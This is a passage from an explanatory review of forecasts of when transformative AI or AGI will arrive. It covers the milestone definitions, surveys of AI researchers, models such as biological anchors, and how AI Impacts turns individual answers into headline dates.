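# Reviews of the Evidence on When Transformative AI Will Arrive, 2016 to 2025

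## What the reviews try to date and what they draw on

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or have some stated effect on the world. By the middle of the 2010s people had made many such forecasts, using methods with little in common, and a few organisations began to collect them, compare them and draw an overall picture or date from them. Some of the resulting reviews only list predictions, while others give them numerical weights or end in one person's considered judgement. People have relied on this work to make decisions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016. Its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky (2016), wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he would have ranked the subject lower had he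 not seen a real chance of very powerful AI within twenty years.

### Four milestones

Karnofsky wanted to date the arrival of what he called transformative AI (TAI), which he defined in two ways. Roughly, TAI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a list of three kinds of AI, any of which counts. The first is AI that could, unaided, do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a change. The second is AI that could do, for about what it costs to hire people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is AI technology that drives the change directly, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons. Karnofsky granted that neither definition strictly implies the other. The difference affects dates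 because the rough definition requires the change to happen, while the items about scientists and jobs require only that systems could do the work.

People also tend to underrate the size of the change. Luke Muehlhauser (2019) found in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most readers misunderstood the definition, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger on those measures than the change from the Black Death or the two world wars. The charts show the scale but don't provide a test for transformative AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that, even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from clear what it would mean for an advance in AI to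 cause a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but each source sets its own test. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, uses a test with four conditions, one of which involves robots. Benjamin Todd, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, thinks the Metaculus test is both too strict and too loose. A system that could do most remote office jobs might fail it because robotics lags behind, while another could pass without being able to complete a long project or come up with a new scientific idea. Karnofsky meant TAI to be a less restrictive term than AGI. TAI could come first, because a system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed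 experiments might speed up research enough to be transformative while remaining worse than people at much else.

Surveys of AI researchers have used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with two meanings. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the third survey in a series, defined it much more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

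The same survey asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The instruction about feasibility applies here too, so FAOL could arrive before any employer had replaced a worker. It seems to be nearly the same event as HLMI, but respondents placed it decades later.

These definitions are easy to confuse. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to the results of Grace and colleagues. They also write that FAOL requires economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out.

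The RAND review gives an example of why forecasts of different milestones can't be compared directly. A computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030, and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because the computer scientist is dating when some laboratory has a capable system and the economist is dating a change in the labour market. In between, firms have to build the system into their products and routines. This can take a long time. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adopters. It can also be quick, since software spreads through the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. So the fifteen-year gap might reflect only how fast the economist expects AI to spread, and she may agree with the computer scientist about when AGI will arrive. Averaging 2030 and 2045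 would not give a forecast of either event.

### How to read a date

Forecasters usually give probabilities for several years rather than name a single one. A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Each of those years is a quantile, the year by which the probability reaches a given level. The 50% quantile, here 2050, is the median date, which reviews and newspapers quote most.

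If the forecaster gave a probability for every year, the result would be a curve called the cumulative distribution, F(t), which gives the probability that AGI has arrived by year t. In the example, F(2035) = 0.10, F(2050) = 0.50 and F(2100) = 0.90. The curve never falls, because a milestone once reached stays reached. The chance of arrival between 2035 and 2050 is 0.50 − 0.10, or 40%. The last 10% covers arrival after 2100 and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Some forecasts put so much probability on these two outcomes that the curve doesn't reach one half by the end of the century, and the median date is then "after 2100".

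A median of 2050 means the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after 2050 as before it, though readers easily mistake it for the year she expects AGI. The median also hides the spread. The forecaster in the example puts 10% at 2035 and 90% at 2100, but another with the same median might put 10% at 2045 and 90% at 2060. This difference matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2035, since the second forecaster puts the chance of that well below 10%. The first forecast is also lopsided, with 15 years between its 10% and 50% points and 50 years between its 50% and 90% points. Lopsided forecasts like this are common in the field because there is a limit to how soon AGI can arrive but not to how late.

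Most sources publish only two or three points on a probability distribution over arrival dates. To compare sources at the same years, reviewers have to estimate the rest, usually by fitting a smooth curve, so any figure between the published points depends partly on the reviewer's choice of curve. Some sources give even less, such as Karnofsky's 2016 post, which has a probability for one twenty-year window and no median.

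### Surveys, models and judgements

Every review draws on some mixture of three kinds of evidence. The first is surveys, which put the same questions to many AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the best-known series, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues point out that they are not trained forecasters. Karnofsky worried mainly that respondents answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate.

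Models are explicit calculations from stated assumptions, so critics can see which assumption to dispute. The one that reviewers cite most is the *biological anchors* model, which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much computation it might take to train a transformative system, basing her estimates on biological quantities such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or all the computation that evolution needed to produce the brain. She then projected when someone could afford that much computation, given better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets. The anchors range from about 10^24 to about 10^52 operations, so the forecast depends heavily on how much weight each one gets.

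Judgements are what a person or group believes after weighing everything they know. They come from individuals, such as Karnofsky and Cotra, and from groups, such as Metaculus and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Judgements can take in evidence that no model covers, but outsiders can't check the reasoning step by step. They also overlap with the other materials. A 2023 review by the research organisation Epoch AI separates models from judgements but lists Cotra under both, for her model and for a personal forecast two years later that still relied on it.

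Reviews can also differ on which milestone a forecast was about. Epoch AI reports that eight members of Samotsvety forecast when a system would pass an adversarial Turing test (an imitation game with a hostile judge) against a top-5% human who can consult experts. The table in *Shrinking AGI timelines* lists the same team under the four-part Metaculus definition.

Models also differ in whether they take the inside view or the outside view. Cotra took the inside view, forecasting from details such as how fast chips improve, how much firms will spend, and what the algorithms need. A forecaster taking the outside view ignores most of these details and considers how often similar things happen. The standard example is Tom Davidson's *semi-informative priors* model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2021. Davidson treated the history of AI research as a series of trials, all failures so far,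 and used that record to estimate the next trial's chance of success.

Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, by which the chance of success after n straight failures is 1/(n + 2). The rule gives a chance of one half for the first trial, which is absurd for AI research in 1956, when the field began. Davidson therefore used a wider family of rules that let the forecaster choose the starting chance. In a simple version, a starting chance of 1 in k becomes 1 in (k + n) after n failures. If k is 300 and each calendar year is one trial, there have been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 364 and the chance over the sixteen years to 2036 is about 4%. Other choices change the answer. For example, a forecaster could count each researcher's year of work as a trial, which would put many more trials in recent years than in early ones because the number of researchers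 has grown quickly.

Epoch AI sorted the other models it reviewed in the same way. It classed a model of when it will be possible to scan and simulate a whole human brain as inside-view. It classed two others as outside-view, one that extrapolates the rate of important discoveries in AI and one based on how often the world economy has shifted to a faster mode of growth. The outside-view models gave later dates, largely because they put a lot of probability on arrival centuries from now. An inside-view forecast that extrapolates known inputs makes no allowance for a breakthrough nobody has thought of.

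### Who wrote the reviews

Several of the organisations belong to the effective altruism movement or developed close to it. Its members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Open Philanthropy funds work on that principle, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit, gives career advice based on it. These organisations share staff, friends and funders, which affects how far their reviews count as separate evidence.

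AI Impacts began as a collection of web posts, each on one question or body of evidence, which its staff planned to keep revising. Open Philanthropy's first review was a summary of surveys and trends by Muehlhauser and a post by Karnofsky that drew on it. Karnofsky reviewed the evidence again in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes, when he could also use models by Cotra and Davidson. Epoch AI's staff then rated the trustworthiness of each model and forecast and averaged them, using the ratings as weights. Todd compared five groups of forecasters for 80,000 Hours without combining their forecasts.

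Outside this circle, governments supported the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a synthesis of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, served as its secretariat. Academic writers have mostly studied the forecasts themselves, as Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did in a 2015 book chapter on past predictions. In 2025, RAND published an assessment for European policymakers by Maximilian Negele and colleagues. It then published the review by Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models drafted most of their text.

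| Date | Author | Body | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala | Academic book chapter | Analysis of past predictions |
| From 2015 | Katja Grace and others | AI Impacts | Collection of predictions and surveys, with revisions over time |
| 2015–2016 | Luke Muehlhauser, then Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Summary of surveys and trends, then the reviewer's own judgement |
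| 2021 | Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, on his own blog | The reviewer's own judgement, drawing on models and surveys |
| 2023 | Staff of Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Numerical weighting, with models and judgements averaged separately |
| 2025, second edition 2026 | Expert group with Yoshua Bengio as chair | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Synthesis of published research, with government support |
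| 2025, with later updates | Benjamin Todd | 80,000 Hours | Comparison of five groups of forecasters |
| 2025 | Maximilian Negele and colleagues | RAND | Policy assessment for Europe |
| 2026 | Sarma and colleagues | RAND | Review of forecasting methods, type by type |

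## AI Impacts' collections of predictions and surveys

At the end of 2014, AI Impacts began publishing records of predictions about human-level AI, with notes on who took part in each survey, what the organisers asked and how the answers might mislead. AI Impacts doesn't combine the predicted dates into a single estimate, so readers have to decide which surveys to trust.

### From 95 predictions to 1,300

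The oldest part of the collection came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In 2012 MIRI commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather public predictions of human-level AI. *How we're predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2015) analysed the 95 entries and reported that experts contradicted one another considerably and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. People most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

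Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the dataset had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and treated the 62 entries labeled "expert authority" as the experts. An AI researcher who argued from hardware trends could therefore count as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was a mistake. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the person's field and found that 54% of those by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data were sparse, but the groups seemed to differ.

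*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the dataset had been cleaned by then. AI Impacts staff removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, survey results entered as single predictions, and entries not about general AI. They also added a few predictions they knew of, which left 65.

They also had to turn loose statements into dates. For each person, they recorded the latest year for which she implied AI was less likely than not, and the earliest year from which she implied it was more likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" gives a "less likely" year of 2050 and no "more likely" year. The medians were 2033 for "less likely" and 2037 for "more likely". The "more likely" dates can be too late, because if an interviewer asks about 2060, a person who expects AI by 2020 is recorded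 under 2060.

In 2015 AI Impacts added the surveys it knew of, which brought the total to about 1,300 predictions. That total overstates how much evidence the database contains. AI Impacts (2015) points out that 888 of the predictions came from one informal online poll, which Bruce Klein ran in 2007. AI Impacts knew little about the respondents except that they were acquaintances of an AGI enthusiast. The other nine surveys supplied roughly 350 predictions, and the 65 statements, which did not come from surveys, make up the rest.

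AI Impacts didn't take a median across all 1,300. Six surveys asked for the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI, and their medians all fell between 2040 and 2050. The median for the individual statements was 2042, though the medians for AGI researchers and futurists were in the early 2030s. The median was also 2042 for the 41 statements made since 2000. Among those, it was 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers, 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers, and 2101 for the six people who fitted no category.

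### Twenty surveys

AI Impacts has a separate list of surveys, *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which its staff last changed in January 2024. It covers 20 surveys, the earliest from 1972. Most of those before 2016 were small, and many took place at conferences. In one, 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI were asked when a machine would pass the Turing test. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, polled 35 people at a 2011 conference on the effects of AGI. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people, about half of them AGI researchers. Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups, each of which has its own row in the list.

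The later surveys reached more people. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, put Müller and Bostrom's question to AI researchers, robotics researchers and readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. At three AI conferences in 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked when AI could do various shares of the work people are paid for. In late 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed authors from two machine learning conferences. The list also has AI Impacts' own surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. These are the rows with a 50% year:

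| Year | Survey and group | Respondents | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AGI conference | 21 | – | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2011 | FHI, conference on effects of AGI | 35 | 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| 2011–12 | Kruel interviews | 37 | – | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| 2012 | Müller and Bostrom, AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| 2012 | Müller and Bostrom, philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
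| 2013 | Müller and Bostrom, 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2013 | Müller and Bostrom, Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| 2017 | Walsh, AI experts | 200 | – | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 2017 | Walsh, robotics experts | 101 | – | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| 2017 | Walsh, non-experts | 548 | – | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
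| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 164 | 40% | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 296 | 20% | 2039 | 2059 | 2119 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 461 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 1,714 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

AI Impacts gives no response rate for Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, and the 40% comes from their paper. For its own 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts lists fewer respondents than took part overall, presumably because it counts only those who answered this question.

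AI Impacts summarises the list as twelve surveys with 50% dates between 2035 and 2074, but the table has thirteen because the summary leaves out the 2023 survey. The summary is also out of date in placing the 10% dates from surveys after 2016 in the 2030s, with one exception in 2046. The table gives 2029 for the 2022 survey and 2027 for the 2023 survey, so it is a safer guide than the summary.

Several surveys do not give a date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AI reaching a milestone. In 2016 Oren Etzioni polled 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, including many leading researchers. He asked when they thought superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, would arrive, and offered four answers. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years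 and 25% chose never. Walsh notes that this poll is hard to compare with a survey that asked for probabilities of a lesser milestone.

### Who answers and who publishes

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, regardless of what they know about it, and that the most optimistic are more likely to work on AGI. Experts' predicted dates would then be too early on average even if each expert reasoned well. AI Impacts used the gap between groups' predictions as a rough upper limit on this bias, which is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. At the time, 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers. It concluded that the collected predictions were probably too early by "roughly decades".

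The gap has other possible explanations. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, suggested that AGI researchers might underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people commonly do. Or they might be right, since they are closest to the work and could see progress before others do, in which case their dates deserve more weight than everyone else's. Grace considered whether the shape of each group's predictions could show which explanation is correct, but all of them would produce similar curves.

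Walsh's survey somewhat supports the idea that the early surveys asked an unusually optimistic group. He suspected that Müller and Bostrom's results were skewed early because 72 of their 170 respondents came from AGI conferences. Using their definition, he got 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from robotics experts, at least two decades after their overall median of 2040. However, the 29 most-cited AI authors who answered Müller and Bostrom also gave 2040, the same as the AGI group. That is weak evidence, given the small number of people and the 29% response rate, but it suggests that AGI enthusiasts may not fully explain the early dates.

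The claim that outsiders expect AI later than experts looks weaker. It relies on six people in the MIRI data, and the 548 non-experts in Walsh's survey gave a median of 2039, more than twenty years earlier than his experts' median. Those non-experts don't represent the public either, because they were readers who had chosen an article about AI and then filled in a questionnaire.

A second kind of bias affects which predictions get into print. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect early dates to be over-represented. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more cause for concern and more to write about than someone who expects it in a century. Suppose ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest will probably leave it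 out, so a collector would find only the early dates. Collectors can also introduce the bias. The original dataset included Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not Kapor's.

Surveys should suffer less from this bias, because people who have nothing striking to say still answer. AI Impacts therefore compared survey medians with public statements by similar kinds of people. The median for Kruel's AI researchers was 11 years later than for comparable statements, and the median for his AGI researchers was 2 years earlier. The median from William Bainbridge's 2005 survey of contributors to a series of technology reports was 23 years later. AI Impacts very roughly estimated the overall difference at less than a decade. For three of the seven comparisons it reported only "in range", and the ranges were up to 32 years wide.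 For the reason given above, the dates in the statements may also be later than the true medians of the people who made them, so the real gap could be larger.

AI Impacts found little sign that people tend to predict AI within their own lifetimes, a bias that people often allege. If this bias were common, older people would predict earlier dates. The correlation between age and the predicted number of years until AI was −0.017, or practically zero.

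The surveys also asked about different milestones, which accounts for part of the gap between the earliest date, 2035, and the latest, 2074. The 2035 date comes from Kruel's interviews, which asked when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts notes that this might happen before full human-level AI. The 2074 date is for a single system that can do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do.

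### Two surveys that don't fit

The 1972 survey, which Donald Michie reported, is more than thirty years older than any other on the list. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Slightly under a third expected human-level AI within 20 years, a similar share chose 50 years, and the rest expected it later. The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022.

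Michie's survey counts against the common belief that early AI researchers all thought success was close. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that its median prediction was further off than those of almost all later surveys, which mostly gave 30 to 40 years. The questionnaire seems to have had only five possible answers, so some people who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up. Public statements from the period were more hopeful. The six earliest in the cleaned MIRI data all put AI less than 30 years away. But the original data had only 11 predictions from before 1980 other than Michie's, far fewer than the number of people in his survey. The scientists he surveyed were still too optimistic, since well over half expected human-level AI by 2022 and it had not arrived by then.

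Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Most said 5% to 10%. At a constant rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson concluded more cautiously that human-level AI was at least a century away.

The method is appealing because researchers know the recent history of their own subfield better than they know the future of AI, and they have less reason to be hopeful about what has already happened. But it depends on a steady rate of progress, and the answers give mixed support for that. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), only one respondent saw progress speeding up. In the table on the same page, which runs to 2017, four of the nine answers to that question report acceleration, including one about language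 and one about robotics. The sample is also informal, and answers range from below 0.5% to "past human-level 20 years ago". AI Impacts asked similar questions in its 2016 survey and saw no sign of such long timelines, though it did not analyse the answers closely.

### One survey, several dates

Reviewers sometimes cite different forecast years from the same survey. AI Impacts gives 2074 for the 99% milestone in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, while others give 2068. The median respondent gave the milestone a 50% chance within 50 years of 2018, or by 2068. The researchers also fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, which gave 56 years, or 2074.

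In their survey, the choice of milestone made a larger difference to the forecast. They defined TAI as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. When they asked when AI systems could collectively do half of all paid tasks, the median answer was 10 years, or 2028. For 90% of tasks it was 25 years, or 2043. The question was about what AI could do, not whether it would replace people, but the milestone for 2028 is still closer to their definition of TAI than the one for the date in AI Impacts' list.

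Sources also give different forecast dates for the 2016 survey. AI Impacts lists 2061. Zhang and colleagues combined the same answers by another method and got 2058. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey, uses 2057 when it compares the result with Walsh's. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in any of the forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues give 2060 for their own survey, one year later than AI Impacts gives for it. Since this is close to the 2016 survey's 2058, they suggest that researchers' views were stable between 2016 and 2019. But most of their respondents were asked about an easier milestone, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 question required machines to do every task, and to do it more cheaply as well as better. If views were stable, the easier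 milestone should have had an earlier date. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 2016 question with 49 people who had answered it the first time. The group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

Walsh's 90% dates, with medians of 2109 and 2118, also need care. The latest year he offered was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", so the medians must depend on some assumption about what "after 2100" meant.

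### What a list can show

Because AI Impacts keeps the surveys separate, readers can choose those with a suitable definition or group of respondents and see how much the choice changes the predicted date. The spread also limits how accurate individual predictions can be. If one person says 2030 and another says 2100, at least one is wrong by 35 years or more. AI Impacts thinks the predictions might still be informative when taken together, but listing them isn't enough to establish this.

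Agreement between the surveys also doesn't show that the date is right. When Grace (2015) first published the list in *A summary of AI surveys*, almost all the 50% dates fell between 2040 and 2050. She thought this was probably mostly because people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. Some of the surveys also come from the same source. Of the thirteen that give a 50% date, four are groups in Müller and Bostrom's study and three are AI Impacts' own.

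AI Impacts has kept some parts of the collection more up to date than others. An old copy of the survey list is still on its original website, marked as out of date, and gives 50% dates from 2035 to 2050 for every survey except the one from 2016. The current list includes surveys up to 2023 but not AI Impacts' own 2024 survey. The overview page dates from May 2023 and still puts the 50% dates of the most recent surveys in the 2050s, although the 2022 survey gave 2060 and the 2023 survey gave 2047. The database of individual statements has nothing from after 2015, but Zhang and colleagues cite the 1,300 predictions as a count for 2018.

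## How the answers of surveyed AI researchers are turned into one date

AI Impacts does not combine the surveys it collects, but it summarizes each of its own surveys with a single headline year, which later reviews mostly quote. Sarma and colleagues, for example, begin their account of expert surveys with 2060 and 2047, the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and discuss the effects of wording afterwards. Each date was calculated in several steps, some of which can shift the result by decades.

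### Four surveys

In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone whose contact details it could find. Participants from the two original conferences answered much like the full sample, so adding venues probably explains little of the change in results.

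According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents received $50, and non-respondents received reminders. In 2022, several reminders raised the response rate from 8–9% to about 17%.

The 15% response rate in 2023 may be normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which lists of more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. Whether the people who didn't answer think differently matters more than the rate. AI Impacts found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and this group expects HLMI earlier, so full participation might make the date slightly earlier. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive,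 so the survey didn't attract mainly enthusiasts, but most respondents were also estimating a date for something they had not studied closely.

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published its results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the design. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, or 10%, and had 1,580 left after removing people they had invited by mistake. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the six venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old on publication.

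The table gives the 50% dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour (FAOL).

| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. The difference is probably rounding, since Grace and colleagues give the same forecast as 37 years.

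### Three answers from each person

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts puts most questions to only a random part of the sample. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Each gave three points on a curve of probability over time, in one of two randomly assigned formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for FAOL).

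Researchers answer the two question formats differently, although logically the answers should agree. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, lists the raw responses from 2023. For HLMI, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format were 5, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-years format they were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. So respondents typically said 20 years when asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, but gave it only a 30% chance when asked about 20 years directly.

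After fitting and averaging, the fixed-probabilities answers give a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years of 2023, and the fixed-years answers give a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two. If AI Impacts had used only one format, it would have published a date of about 2040 or 2057. That 17-year difference is larger than the widely discussed 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

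The shift to earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 still looks real. Fixed-years questions gave later dates than fixed-probabilities questions in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and each survey mixed the two formats in the same way, so the effect should largely cancel in comparisons between surveys. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 37 years from 2022. Grace and colleagues also tested the change within the fixed-probabilities group alone and found it statistically significant (p = 0.0001). The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' expectations changed than they are for any particular arrival year.

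### Fitting a curve to each person

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points so that it can combine answers given in the two formats. Gamma distributions give smooth curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%, and each curve is set by two numbers, a shape and a scale. The program picks the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities.

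A respondent who gives the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions puts 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years comes close, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two of a person's points but usually not all three.

Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He found that when the program couldn't match all three points, it tended to match two and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error counts this as a small miss of ten percentage points, although it cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in several thousand.

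He tried a different measure of error, the log loss, which penalises misses near 0% and 100% much more heavily. He also tried other families of curves, including a proprietary one of his own that passes through all three points. The combined result hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones have so little effect on the combined result.

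Curve fitting probably matters more for FAOL than this suggests. The median fixed-years answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Someone who gives those answers hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so that year, well beyond the last date in the question, depends on the shape of the chosen curve. For HLMI, the median fixed-years answer reached 50% within the period the survey asked about.

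### Averaging the curves

AI Impacts then averages the curves year by year. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI has arrived by year t, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on for n people, the combined curve is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5.

Averaging the researchers' answers would not work because a few of them are enormous. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, against a median of 20. For FAOL, the mean was about 784,000 years.

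Averaging probabilities limits the effect of extreme answers, since nobody can go below 0% or above 100%, but the result is not the view of a typical respondent. Suppose three people's probabilities of HLMI by 2047 are 95%, 45% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 2047, even though two of the three think HLMI probably won't have arrived by then. Something similar seems to have happened in the survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent reached 50% at 20 years and the averaged curves at 17. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent reached 50% at 40 years and the averaged curves at 34.

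Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The median curve starts lower and finishes higher than the mean curve, so it gives later dates for small probabilities, earlier dates for large ones, and a more confident forecast overall. The difference is greatest for FAOL. Around 2080 to 2100, respondents' curves fall into two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The mean lies between them, at a probability that few respondents hold. The median can jump quickly from the low cluster to the high one once the high one contains more than half of the respondents.

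Some forecasters recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and averages the logarithms. It gives more weight to extreme forecasts than the ordinary mean does. Forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to about 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% to about 1.0%, whereas the ordinary mean is about 5% in both cases. The method can't be used on the raw survey data because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, which have no usable odds. Adamczewski could apply it only after trimming the extreme answers. When he raised all answers below about 10% to 10% and lowered all answers above about 90% to 90%, the results roughly matched the ordinary mean. So the published method in effect ignores differences among forecasts beyond those limits, although half the respondents were asked specifically about the 10% and 90% points.

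Readers can also overestimate how much the researchers agreed. The shaded band on the survey papers' charts, labelled as a 95% confidence interval, shows how precisely the survey measured the average. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people took part. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

### Why jobs come so much later than tasks

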